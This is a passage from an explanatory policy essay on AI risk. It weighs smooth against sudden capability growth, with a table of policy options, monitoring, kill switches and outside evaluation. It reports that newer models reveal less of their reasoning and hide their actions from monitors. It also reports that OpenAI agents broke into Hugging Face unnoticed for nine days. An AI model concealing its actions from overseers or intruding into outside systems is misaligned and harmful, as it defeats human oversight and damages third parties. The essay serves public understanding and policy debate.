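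These results are more worrying together than separately, because monitors will have to rely more on actions if models write down less of their reasoning, and newer models seem better at hiding their actions too. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI may have learned how to catch the agents of July 2026 while their successors were becoming harder to detect.

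### Which policies depend on the answer?

Regulators who plan to respond to accidents are betting that a small one will come first and leave them time to act before a large one. Many safety tests involve a similar bet. If AI improves tenfold a year and developers test it every three months, it will be less than twice as capable at each test as at the one before, so developers could safely stop at half the dangerous level. That margin would be far too small if a single release could be 41 times as capable as the last, as in the earlier example with year-long generations.

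If a late jump is likely, governments have to act before it happens. They might limit automated AI research or the largest training runs while the evidence of danger is still weak, and if no jump comes, they will have delayed cures for nothing. If the main danger is that people gradually lose influence, such limits would only delay that loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring AI's share of the economy. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up the economic benefits could fall behind.

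| Policy | If progress stays smooth | If there is a late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to accidents as they happen | Works if governments can keep up | Fails when it matters most |
| Limit automated AI research in advance | Buys time, but may delay cures | May be the last chance to act |
| Protect people's incomes and political influence | Needed for decades | Helps mainly before the jump |
| Secure laboratories and inspect unreleased models | Catches problems while they are small | Makes escape and theft harder |

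In either case, it is worth having good security and inspection, rules that require companies to report incidents, and research into keeping models' reasoning readable. Outsiders also need to see models before release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. Kill switches would be useful too, but only with good monitoring. OpenAI could have shut its agents down as soon as they broke into Hugging Face, but it took nine days to discover the break-in.
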